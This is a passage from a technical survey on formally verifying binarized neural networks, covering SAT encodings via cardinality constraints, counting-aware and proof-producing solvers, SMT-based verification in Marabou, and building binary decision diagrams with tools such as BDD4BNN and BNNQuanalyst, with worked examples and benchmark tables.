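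Even with exact sums, the verifier must match the device's rounding rule, because a small mismatch can change an output. Giacobbe and colleagues define the scaling step as truncation towards zero but encode it as an arithmetic right shift. The two can differ only when the sum is negative. For example, truncating $-1/2$ gives 0, while shifting the integer $-1$ right by one place gives $-1$. A neuron with a bias of 1 would then output 1 under the definition and 0 under the encoding.

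## Binarized networks as Boolean formulas for SAT solvers

A binarized neuron sums products that are each +1 or −1 and outputs a single bit, so one integer can replace its bias and normalization parameters before solving starts. This leaves a counting condition that a SAT solver can work with.

### The neuron as a counting condition

Take a neuron with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, all +1 or −1, and a real-valued bias $b$. After batch normalization and the sign function, it outputs +1 exactly when

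$$\alpha\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j x_j + b-\mu}{\sigma}+\gamma \;\ge\; 0$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is positive, so the next step depends only on the sign of the normalization weight $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is positive, dividing by $\alpha/\sigma$ and moving the constants to the right gives

$$\sum_j w_j x_j \;\ge\; \tau, \qquad \tau = \mu - b - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is negative, the division reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is at most $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the inputs have no effect and the neuron outputs +1 whenever $\gamma \ge 0$.

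The sum can now become a count. Let $x_j$ also stand for the statement "input $j$ is +1", and let the literal $\ell_j$ be $x_j$ if the weight is +1 and its negation $\neg x_j$ if the weight is −1. Then $\ell_j$ is true exactly when input and weight agree. With $t$ agreements the sum is $2t-n$, so the condition for positive $\alpha$ is $t \ge (\tau+n)/2$. Since $t$ is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up changes nothing. With $y$ for "the output is +1", the neuron becomes

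$$y \;\Leftrightarrow\; \ell_1+\dots+\ell_n \ge k, \qquad k=\left\lceil \frac{\tau+n}{2}\right\rceil$$

where each true literal counts as 1. This is a cardinality constraint tied to an output, and it describes the neuron exactly.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (+, +, −, +, −) and the threshold $\tau = 0.7$, for example from $b=0$, $\mu=1$, $\sigma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.15$. The literals are $x_1, x_2, \neg x_3, x_4, \neg x_5$, and $k=\lceil 5.7/2\rceil=3$. The output is +1 exactly when at least three of the five literals are true. For the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1), the first, third and fourth literals are true, so the output is +1. The original formula gives the same output because the weighted sum, 1, exceeds 0.7.

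If the signs of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both changed, the threshold is still 0.7, but the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is at most 0.7, so at most $\lfloor 2.85\rfloor = 2$ of the 5 literals are true. This is the same as requiring at least 3 of the negated literals $\neg x_1, \neg x_2, x_3, \neg x_4, x_5$ to be true, so a solver only needs to handle "at least" constraints.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first two papers to translate such networks into SAT. For negative $\alpha$, its printed rule rounds the threshold down but does not reverse the inequality. Applied literally to the neuron above, the rule gives the wrong output on all 32 inputs. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reverses the inequality correctly.

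The output layer reduces to counting too. Subtracting class $j$'s score from class $i$'s cancels the inputs with equal weights for both classes, and each of the others contributes +2 or −2, so "class $i$ scores higher than class $j$" is a cardinality constraint over the inputs whose weights differ. The formula for a local robustness query is the conjunction of the constraints for all neurons, a description of the input region, and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so any satisfying assignment contains a counterexample.

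### From counts to clauses

Standard SAT solvers take a list of clauses, each a set of literals joined by "or", and every clause has to hold. A count such as "at least 3 of 5" must therefore be translated into clauses. The direct translation requires every group of three literals to contain a true one, which takes 10 clauses. Tying the condition to the output in both directions takes 20. With 100 inputs and $k=50$, a single direction already needs about $10^{29}$ clauses.

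Practical encodings add auxiliary variables that keep a running count. The sequential counter, which Narodytska and colleagues used, has a variable $r_{i,j}$ for the statement "at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true", defined by

$$r_{i,j} \;\Leftrightarrow\; (\ell_i \wedge r_{i-1,\,j-1}) \vee r_{i-1,\,j}$$

The first $i$ literals include at least $j$ true ones if the first $i-1$ already do, or if the first $i-1$ include at least $j-1$ and the $i$-th is true. In the example input above, the running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, so $r_{5,3}$ is true. One more equivalence links $r_{5,3}$ to the output $y$.

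A neuron with $n$ inputs needs roughly $nk$ definitions. Each defines one auxiliary variable and becomes four clauses. For 200 inputs and $k=100$, that is up to 20,000 auxiliary variables and 80,000 clauses. A layer of 100 such neurons can need 8 million clauses, even though its weights fit in 2.5 kilobytes.

### The first encodings

Narodytska and colleagues tested this encoding on MNIST and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographic backgrounds. Their network first converted each gray pixel to a single bit and had four internal blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others. It correctly classified 95.7 percent of ordinary MNIST digits and about 70 percent of the images in each variant. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

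The experiments used 200 correctly classified images from each data set, allowed every pixel to change by at most 1, 3 or 5 gray levels, and set a limit of 300 seconds per image. On MNIST with changes of at most 1 gray level, the SAT solver Glucose solved 180 images, compared with 130 for an integer linear programming solver on an equivalent encoding. Later work, such as *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025), continues the integer programming approach.

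Narodytska and colleagues also split the formula in two. One solver proposes an output for the first block, and a second checks whether the rest of the network can turn that output into a misclassification. If it can't, the second solver returns the part of the output that rules out a misclassification, and the first avoids every output that shares that part. Splitting the formula was faster on average for ordinary and rotated digits, but it solved fewer of the cases with ordinary digits.

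The solver settled many images by finding a counterexample, so the number settled overstates how often the method proved robustness. On digits with photographic backgrounds, Glucose settled 191 of 200 images at radius 1 and proved 138 robust. At radius 3, it settled 107 and proved 20 robust.

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues independently developed a SAT translation at about the same time in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), using tools for checking hardware circuits. They made the formula smaller by sharing sums between neurons. Suppose a second neuron has the weights (+, +, −, −, +). Its first three weights match those of the five-input neuron, so both can use one count of how many of $x_1, x_2, \neg x_3$ are true. If a set of neurons $I$ has identical weights on a set of inputs $J$, sharing saves $(|I|-1)\cdot|J|$ counting steps. Finding the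 best set to share is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues used a fast greedy search.

They asked whether any input could give two classes, such as "stop sign" and "priority road", a high score at once. The table shows some of their results on MNIST and German traffic signs, with a 90-minute time limit.

| Network | Score required of both classes | Does such an input exist? | Time without sharing | Time with sharing |
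|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 inputs, 3 layers of 100 | 18% | yes | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| same | 60% | yes | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| same | 90% | no | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 2,352 inputs, 3 layers of 500 | 18% | yes | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| same | 60% | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| same | 95% | no | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 layers of 1,000 | 40% | yes | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

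Sharing usually cut the solving time by at least half, and the solver could not handle the networks with layers of 1,000 neurons without it. But every answer for those networks was an example input rather than a proof that no such input exists. The largest network for which Cheng and colleagues obtained such a proof had layers of 500 neurons, and sharing slowed the solver on that network. The hard case at 60 percent is probably close to the score at which the answer changes from yes to no.

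### A solver that counts

The formula's size is only part of what makes it hard to solve. A modern SAT solver guesses the value of a variable, works out which other values follow (propagation), and repeats these steps until it satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. The search is fast if each guess determines the values of many other variables.

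*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that binarized neurons propagate poorly. If two literals of the five-input neuron are false and the output is known to be +1, the other three must be true. If the output is unknown, as is usual for neurons in the middle of a network, the solver can infer nothing about the other three, so it has to guess many values before it meets a contradiction. The paper proposes setting small weights to zero during training, which shortens the constraints, and reports speedups of more than 10 to 20 times.

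Jia and Rinard changed the solver as well as the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, extends MiniSat to store each neuron as one constraint instead of thousands of clauses. For each constraint, it counts how many literals are true and how many are false so far, and updates these counts whenever it assigns a variable. It then applies the following rules.

| What the solver knows | What follows | In the five-input neuron |
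|---|---|---|
| $y$ is true and $n-k$ literals are false | all other literals are true | two false literals settle the other three |
| $y$ is false and $k-1$ literals are true | all other literals are false | two true literals settle the other three |
| $k$ literals are true | $y$ is true | three true literals settle the output |
| $n-k+1$ literals are false | $y$ is false | three false literals settle the output |

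To isolate the effect of the solver, Jia and Rinard ran several solvers on the same networks. On a large MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average. RoundingSat, which reasons about linear inequalities over Boolean variables, took 34 seconds, the SMT solver Z3 took 147, and MiniSat with sequential counters took 226. MiniSatCS was the fastest on every network they tried, though sometimes by less than a factor of two.

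### Training networks that are easy to verify

Changes to training brought even larger gains. Before the last of these changes, MiniSatCS averaged 2,595 seconds on a network of the same architecture and exceeded the one-hour limit on 70 percent of images.

The first change spreads the zero weights across all layers. Setting weights below a threshold to zero, as Narodytska and colleagues did, left a small MNIST network with 81 percent zeros overall. Most of them were in one large fully connected layer, and the first convolutional layer had only 16 percent. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each nonzero weight there appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number, the mask, and sets the weight to zero when its mask is negative. Training then determines separately whether a weight is kept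 and which sign it has. With BinMask, every layer had at least 83 percent zeros. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.59 to 97.35 percent.

Larger networks also needed smaller thresholds. Jia and Rinard write each constraint as "at most $b$ literals are true" and penalize any threshold $b$ above 5 during training. A small $b$ helps because a few true literals are enough to determine the output. For a large MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the penalty lowered the average $b$ from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.88 to 96.26 percent.

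The networks also had to be robust, since otherwise there would be little to prove. Adversarial training, the usual method, attacks the network during training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that most increases the error. The sign function has no useful gradient, so PGD needs a substitute. With the usual substitute, a network for CIFAR-10 appeared to classify 22.8 percent of images correctly under attack at radius 8/255, but exact verification put the figure at 11.1 percent, because the network had learned to resist the attack better than it resisted perturbations in general. Jia and Rinard switched to a smoother substitute and adjusted its steepness during training to keep the attack as strong as possible. They also trained on counterexamples that MiniSatCS found where the attack had failed. Verified accuracy rose to 22.6 percent,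 while accuracy under attack was 26.4 percent.

Ranking networks by their accuracy under attack can put them in the wrong order. Jia and Rinard trained one small MNIST network for radius 0.1 and another for radius 0.3, then tested both at radius 0.1. The first had higher accuracy under attack (93.5 percent versus 91.7 percent), but the second had higher verified accuracy (90.2 percent versus 89.3 percent).

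The next table compares their networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, using results that Kai Xiao and colleagues published for an exact verifier. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the region. The small network has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. Times include building the formula. "Unresolved" is the share of images on which the real-valued verifier exceeded its 120-second solving limit. The binarized networks had no unresolved images.

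| Data and radius | Network | Time per image, binarized | Time per image, real-valued | Verified accuracy, binarized | Verified accuracy, real-valued | Unresolved, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% | 94.3% | 0.05% |
| | large | 0.11 s | 157 s | 91.7% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| | large | 0.12 s | 204 s | 77.6% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
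| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| | large | 0.18 s | 366 s | 30.5% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| | large | 0.18 s | 422 s | 22.6% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The binarized networks were about 340 to 2,400 times faster to verify, and most of their verification time went to building the formula. Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy comparable in most cases, which is generous for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and for the small MNIST network at radius 0.3. The two rows in which the binarized network has higher verified accuracy don't show that it is more robust, because the unresolved images could more than make up the difference. The binarized networks were also less accurate on unperturbed images. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, they classified about 47 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent for the real-valued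 networks.

Some of the speed also comes from rounding the inputs. The binarized networks round each MNIST pixel, a number from 0 to 1, to a multiple of 0.61. At radius 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0, so the black background of a digit cannot change. Every other pixel can take at most two values. This removes much of the search before the solver starts. The proofs are still valid because the rounding is part of the network.

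The Boolean encoding makes some unusual properties easy to express. Jia and Rinard combined the two MNIST networks trained for radius 0.3 into a system that rejects an image when the networks disagree. An attack succeeds only if one input leads both networks to the same wrong class, and encoding this condition takes a few extra clauses. An attacker could succeed on 17 percent of images, compared with 34 and 22 percent for the networks separately.

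### Networks that are only partly binarized

Many practical designs, such as the image-recognition network XNOR-Net, binarize some layers and keep others at higher precision. A pure SAT encoding does not readily handle the layers that compute with real numbers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks that builds on Reluplex, to support the sign function.

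Marabou keeps a trial value for every neuron. It repairs violated linear equations with a version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, and then repairs violated activation functions. For a sign function $f=\mathrm{sign}(v)$, it sets $f$ to the sign of the current $v$. If repeated repairs don't satisfy all the constraints, it splits the problem into two cases, one with $v\ge 0$ and $f=1$ and the other with $v<0$ and $f=-1$. With $m$ sign functions there can be $2^m$ combinations, so the method depends on ruling out cases early.

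One way to do this is to enclose the sign function in straight lines. If $v$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\frac{2}{u}\,v-1 \;\le\; f \;\le\; 1-\frac{2}{l}\,v, \qquad -1\le f\le 1$$

For example, if $v_1=3x+1$ and $v_2=-4x+2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, interval analysis allows both signs to be −1, so its lower bound on their sum is −2. The linear constraints raise this bound to −8/9. Since the sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, it must be at least 0, so the two signs are never both −1.

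Amir and colleagues first tested a fully binarized MNIST network with six small blocks and 90 percent accuracy. Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries within 5,000 seconds each on eight processor cores. The most important improvement was splitting on the sign functions in early layers whose two cases were most evenly balanced. Marabou solved only 218 queries when it used its default of splitting the input region instead. The queries used radii from 0.1 to 15 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the largest regions consist mostly of inputs that are not images.

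Amir and colleagues then verified a small XNOR-Net with two binarized convolutional blocks and 71 percent accuracy on Fashion MNIST. They believed this was the first formal verification of such a network. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. On average, the 138 proofs of robustness took 9 seconds each and the 65 counterexamples took 22 minutes each. They did not compare Marabou with the SAT-based tools.

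The wider scope makes verification less exact. Marabou treats the values as real numbers, so in the layers that are not binarized, its arithmetic again differs from that of the deployed network. It also replaces $v<0$ with $v\le-\epsilon$ for a small constant $\epsilon$, and the method is sound and complete only if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A SAT solver is a complicated program, and an error in it can cause it to report that a vulnerable network is robust. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, so SAT solvers have long produced proofs that a simpler program can verify. MiniSatCS cannot do this because the standard proof formats have no steps for cardinality constraints.

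Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) closed this gap. They built counting rules like those of MiniSatCS into CryptoMiniSat, a more advanced solver, and extended its proof format to cover them. Their solver also gives shorter reasons for contradictions. If at least $k$ literals are true while the output is false, it records exactly $k$ of the true literals, whereas MiniSatCS records all of them. Both solvers answered all 960 robustness problems in a benchmark, but the slowest problem took 75 seconds with the new solver and 309 with MiniSatCS.

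The proof is a list of clauses, each of which must follow from what came before, and it ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A new kind of step derives a clause from a single neuron. Suppose the solver has established that the output of the five-input neuron is false. Then at most two of its literals are true, so $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\neg x_3$ cannot all be true, which gives the clause $\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3$. To check the step, the checker assumes that this clause is false. Three of the neuron's literals are then true, so its output must be true, which is a contradiction. A machine-checked proof shows that the checker is correct down to its machine code.

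Of the 960 problems, 125 have no counterexample, and these need proofs. Yang and colleagues compared their solver with RoundingSat and with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver working on a clause encoding. They gave each tool 500 seconds per problem.

| Solver | Problems solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, on clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, on linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat with counting constraints | 125 | 124 |

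RoundingSat solved almost every problem, but its checker often ran out of time. On problems that both approaches certified, the new solver and checker together were on average 9 times faster than the clause-based tools. The paper also certifies approximate counts of violating inputs.

While developing the new solver, Yang and colleagues found an error in it by running benchmark problems through the certification tools. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint as a condition on the negated literals. The code negated the literals but not the records its counters used to determine whether a change made a literal true or false. The counters could then be wrong, and the solver drew false conclusions from them. Yang and colleagues write that the error would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

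A checked proof guarantees that the formula has no satisfying assignment, without requiring trust in the solver, but it does not guarantee that the formula describes the deployed network. The checker receives constraints with whole-number thresholds, so another program must already have read the weights, folded the batch normalization into the thresholds, and encoded the input region and the property. If that program failed to reverse the inequality for a negative $\alpha$, the checker would accept a correct proof about a different network.

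Ties can also cause a mismatch. Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if a wrong class scores strictly higher than the right one. If a device breaks ties by choosing the first tied class, it can misclassify an input that the formula treats as safe.

The threshold can also differ if the device evaluates the normalization in floating point. One example is a neuron with five inputs, $b=\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$, $\alpha=-0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$. In exact arithmetic, a sum of 3 gives $-0.3+0.3=0$, so the output is +1 and the constraint is "at most 4 literals are true". In 64-bit floating point, the result is about $-5.6\times10^{-17}$, so the output is −1 and the correct constraint is "at most 3". A device avoids this discrepancy if it stores the whole-number threshold and compares it with the number of true literals.

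## Binarized networks as decision diagrams

A SAT solver handles one question per run. If it shows that an image is vulnerable, it takes further runs to find out which wrong classes an attacker could reach or which pixels matter. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents the network's decision on every input in the region. Building the graph takes most of the time, and many different questions then take little extra time to answer.

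### How a decision diagram works

A decision tree for the function that is true when at least two of the variables $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true has 7 test nodes and 8 leaves if it tests all three variables on every path. A reduced ordered BDD for the same function needs only 4 test nodes and 2 leaves. "Ordered" means that every path tests the variables in the same order. "Reduced" means that the graph has a single leaf for true and a single leaf for false, skips any test whose two branches lead to the same node, and merges nodes that test the same variable and have the same successors. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, they determine the output, so the graph skips $x_3$. If they differ, the output equals $x_3$, and one node for $x_3$ serves both cases.

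Counting the solutions takes one pass from the leaves to the root. The node for $x_3$ has 1 solution. The node for $x_2$ that follows a true $x_1$ has 3, because a true $x_2$ leaves $x_3$ free (2 solutions) and a false $x_2$ leads to the node for $x_3$ (1 solution). The node for $x_2$ that follows a false $x_1$ has 1 solution, so the root has 3 + 1 = 4. The pass visits each node once, however many solutions there are.

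Other operations are fast for similar reasons. Swapping the two leaves negates the function. For a fixed variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, so the diagram of a function that is never true is the false leaf, which can be recognized without a search. Combining two diagrams with "and" takes time proportional to the product of their sizes in the worst case. That is fast for one pair, but a long series of combinations can produce a very large diagram.

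The size also depends on the variable order. Suppose a function of $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs is true when every output equals its corresponding input. If the order puts each output directly after its input, the diagram has $3n+2$ nodes. If all inputs come first, the diagram must distinguish all $2^n$ input combinations before it reaches the outputs, and it has $3\cdot 2^n-1$ nodes. For $n=10$, the two orders give 32 and 3,071 nodes. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools use a fixed order or a heuristic.

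### Learning a diagram through queries

Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi developed a way to obtain such a diagram by adapting Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata (Shih, *Explaining Classifiers*, 2019). The learner starts with a small BDD as its hypothesis and improves it with two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the hypothesis agrees with the network on the whole input region.

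A SAT solver answers the equivalence queries. The method translates the network, the hypothesis and the region into clauses, with five clauses for each BDD node, and adds the condition that the two outputs differ. Any satisfying assignment contains an input on which the hypothesis is wrong, and the learner uses that input to add nodes. If none exists, the hypothesis is correct everywhere in the region and the process stops.

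For a final diagram with $N$ nodes over $m$ variables, the method needs $N$ equivalence queries and $6N^2 + N\log m$ membership queries. Shih tested it on a network with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s. The hardest of the three test images was a drawing of a smile. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, learning the diagram for all inputs within Hamming distance 5 of the smile took about seven hours (25,645 seconds) and produced 12,297 nodes. By the formula above, learning a diagram of that size takes 12,297 runs of the SAT solver and about 900 million runs of the network. The region contains only 8.3 million inputs, so running the network on each one would have been much quicker. At distance 6, the method exceeded the eight-hour limit.

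The approach needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure beyond a translation into clauses. It can also extend a finished diagram to a larger region by using that diagram as the first hypothesis, without starting again. But the learned diagram may give any answer for inputs outside the region.

### Building the diagram from the network's structure

Zhang and colleagues' tool BDD4BNN (2021) builds the diagram directly from the cardinality constraints that describe the neurons, without the queries or a SAT solver. Its extension, BNNQuanalyst (2023), follows the same steps and adds parallel computation.

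The construction starts from a simple diagram for one constraint, "at least $k$ of the literals $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ are true". A program that checks this condition by reading the literals in order only has to remember how many were true and how many were false so far. It can stop as soon as it has seen $k$ true ones, when the condition holds, or $n-k+1$ false ones, when it can no longer hold. The possible pairs of counts before that point form a grid with $k$ rows and $n-k+1$ columns. Each cell becomes one BDD node, and with the two leaves the total is

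$$k(n-k+1)+2$$

The five-input neuron from the previous section has the literals $x_1, x_2, \neg x_3, x_4, \neg x_5$ and $k=3$, so its grid has $3\cdot 3+2 = 11$ nodes. Each cell below gives the literal that the node tests and, after the colon, the number of ways to set the remaining literals so that the condition holds.

| | No false literals so far | 1 false | 2 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true literals so far | $\ell_1$: 16 | $\ell_2$: 5 | $\ell_3$: 1 |
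| 1 true | $\ell_2$: 11 | $\ell_3$: 4 | $\ell_4$: 1 |
| 2 true | $\ell_3$: 7 | $\ell_4$: 3 | $\ell_5$: 1 |

A true literal moves the path down one row, and a false one moves it right one column. The output is +1 if the path leaves the grid at the bottom and −1 if it leaves on the right. For the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1), the first four literals are true, false, true and true. The path goes down, right, down and out at the bottom, so it never tests $\ell_5$. The top left cell shows that 16 of the 32 possible inputs give +1.

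The program fills the grid from the bottom right corner, so both successors of each new node already exist and adding it takes constant time. For a constraint on 784 inputs that describes Hamming distance 200, this took 0.06 seconds, while an older algorithm based on dynamic programming took 1,123 seconds. A single neuron with 784 inputs needs at most 154,058 nodes, whatever its threshold. This depends on the one-bit weights. With arbitrary weights, building the diagram of even one neuron is NP-hard.

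The input region is also defined by a cardinality constraint, since an input lies within Hamming distance $r$ of an image if at least $n-r$ of its positions agree with the image. For example, the grid above describes all inputs within distance 2 of (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), the neuron's own weights. BNNQuanalyst also supports regions in which a chosen set of pixels may take any values and all others stay fixed. The diagram for such a region is a chain with one node for each fixed pixel.

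Next, the tool builds a diagram for each block. For each neuron, it introduces a variable for the output and forms the condition that this variable equals the truth value of the neuron's constraint. It then combines these conditions with "and" into one diagram, which accepts an input vector together with an output vector exactly when the block maps the first to the second. Combining them is the computationally demanding step, because the joined diagram has to track a running count for every neuron at once, with separate nodes for all combinations of counts that can still lead to different outputs.

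To connect two blocks, the tool combines their diagrams with "and" and then removes the variables between them. The resulting diagram accepts an input and a final output if some intermediate vector links the two. The output block has one set of constraints for each class, requiring that class to win against every other. Ties go to the earlier class, so a class must score strictly higher than the classes before it and at least as high as those after it. With 10 classes, this takes 90 constraints. Connecting each set to the rest of the network gives one diagram per class, which contains exactly those inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class.

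A small network with three inputs and two hidden neurons illustrates the whole process. Neuron $y_1$ is +1 when at least two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true, and $y_2$ is +1 when at least two of $x_1, \neg x_2, x_3$ are true. The network chooses class A if both hidden neurons are +1 and class B otherwise. The region consists of all inputs within distance 1 of (+1, +1, +1).

| Input | Hidden neurons | Class |
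|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | (+1, +1) | A |
| (−1, +1, +1) | (+1, −1) | B |
| (+1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1) | A |
| (+1, +1, −1) | (+1, −1) | B |

After the tool removes the hidden variables, the diagram for class A accepts the first and third input vectors. These are exactly the vectors with $x_1$ and $x_3$ both +1, so the diagram has two test nodes, for $x_1$ and $x_3$, and none for $x_2$.

### Keeping the intermediate diagrams small

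Most of the engineering in BNNQuanalyst deals with the intermediate diagrams, which are often much larger than the final ones. The most important technique is input propagation. After finishing a block, the tool computes which output vectors the region can produce and builds the next block only for those. In the small network, $y_1$ is always +1 inside the region, so the output block has to handle two hidden vectors instead of four.

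The savings grow quickly with layer size, because a layer of 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ possible output vectors, while a region with four million inputs can produce at most four million of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two networks with 100 inputs, at distances 2, 3 and 4 from an image of a 0. With input propagation, one worker (a processor thread) took 0.4 to 604 seconds. Without it, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory, even with 39 workers. Input propagation did not help on two small networks when the region was the entire input space, because nearly every hidden vector was reachable and computing the reachable set only added work.

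A second technique, divide-and-conquer, changes the order in which the tool joins the neurons of a block. The tool recursively joins each half of the neurons separately and then combines the two results, instead of adding one neuron at a time to an ever larger diagram. The number of combinations stays the same, but most of them involve smaller diagrams. This made construction 2.3 to 4 times faster on the same two networks.

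Zhang and colleagues also tried to spread the work over many processor cores at three levels.

- At the lowest level, a BDD library called Sylvan runs single operations, such as one "and", in parallel. This helped with large regions. On small ones, the workers spent so much time coordinating that adding more of them slowed the construction down.
- At the level of blocks, the tool builds the two halves of a block at the same time and the output diagrams of different classes at the same time. Together with parallel operations, this worked best. For a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons at distance 4, the time fell from 604 seconds with one worker to 80 with ten and 37 with 39. At distance 2 it rose slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 seconds.
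- At the level of the network, the tool builds all blocks at once. It must then give up input propagation, because no block can wait for the reachable outputs of the one before. Zhang and colleagues expected this to pay off for the entire input space, where input propagation matters least. It brought no improvement there either, since it left fewer workers for each block.

Building a BDD directly from the network's structure is also faster than converting a clause encoding. Zhang and colleagues tried to convert clause encodings of four networks, with between 0.3 and 5.8 million variables, into BDDs, and all 12 attempts timed out after eight hours. Building the diagrams directly took between 0.3 seconds and 30 minutes.

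### How far the construction scales

The experiments used 12 networks trained on MNIST, called P1 to P12, and four trained on Fashion MNIST. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the tool could represent a network on every possible input. It succeeded for P1 to P4, which have 16 to 36 inputs. P4 took 111 seconds with 39 workers, and its ten diagrams had 153 million nodes in total, although the network has only 790 one-bit weights. P5, with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, exceeded the eight-hour limit. P1 to P4 are of little practical use because they classify only 15 to 34 percent of test images correctly, but Zhang and colleagues included them to study the techniques.

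For larger networks, they restricted the region to inputs within a small Hamming distance of an image. The table gives the average construction time in seconds over ten images per network, using 39 workers. Where some constructions ran out of time or memory, the average covers only those that succeeded, and the number in brackets shows how many did.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
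|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | 100 | 50 | 73% | 2.0 | 9.4 | 84 |
| P7 | 100 | 100 | 75% | 3.3 | 64 | 734 |
| P8 | 100 | 50, 20 | 71% | 1.7 | 5.6 | 50 |
| P9 | 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 5.9 | 45 | 1,086 (8 of 10) |
| P10 | 400 | 100 | 83% | 30 | 401 | 8,938 (2 of 10) |
| P11 | 784 | 100 | 85% | 102 | 1,962 (9 of 10) | 5,702 (2 of 10) |
| P12 | 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 45 | 38 | 272 |

BNNQuanalyst finished all 120 cases at distance 3, 119 at distance 4 and 95 at distance 5 across P5 to P12 and the four Fashion MNIST networks. When run with CUDD, the sequential BDD library that BDD4BNN also used, it finished 108 cases at distance 4 and 69 at distance 5.

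The number of neurons in a layer affects construction time more than the number of layers or inputs. Doubling the hidden layer from 50 neurons in P6 to 100 in P7 made construction almost nine times slower at distance 5, while adding a layer of 20 neurons, as in P8, did not slow it down. P12 has the most inputs and layers, but none of its layers has more than 50 neurons, and the tool handled all ten images at distance 5.

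P12 is also the most robust of these networks, which keeps its final diagrams small. If the network assigns the same class to every input in the region, the diagram of that class is the grid that describes the region. For 784 inputs and distance 3, the formula gives $781\cdot 4+2 = 3{,}126$ nodes. On seven images with no misclassified neighbour at that distance, the average size was 3,125, one node fewer because CUDD stores only one leaf. The corresponding diagrams for P9 at distance 4 had about 870,000 nodes on average.

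Some of these regions are small enough to check input by input. Around an image with 100 pixels, about 4.1 million inputs lie within distance 4. Building the diagrams for P7 took 778 seconds on average with one worker, or roughly 5,000 inputs per second. Running P7 once takes about 11,000 additions, so a simple program could test all the inputs in less time. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a program in their comparison. For larger regions, the diagrams are much faster than checking each input. Around an image with 784 pixels, 2.4 trillion inputs lie within distance 5, and BNNQuanalyst covered them for P12 in less than five minutes on average.

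Direct construction is also faster than BDD learning. For the region at distance 5 around the smile, learning took seven hours, while BNNQuanalyst took 0.09 seconds without parallel computation. At distance 7, where the region contains 704 million inputs, it took 0.52 seconds. The two methods produce diagrams of similar size at distance 5, with 12,297 and 13,127 nodes, so the difference in speed comes from how they find the diagram.

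When the region leaves a fixed number of pixels free, its size doesn't depend on the size of the image. With 25 free pixels, it contains $2^{25}$ inputs, or about 34 million. BNNQuanalyst finished every such case with 39 workers. P12 took 31 seconds on average, and P7, which has 100 inputs, took 219 seconds. This again suggests that the width of the layers is the main obstacle.

### Limits of the method

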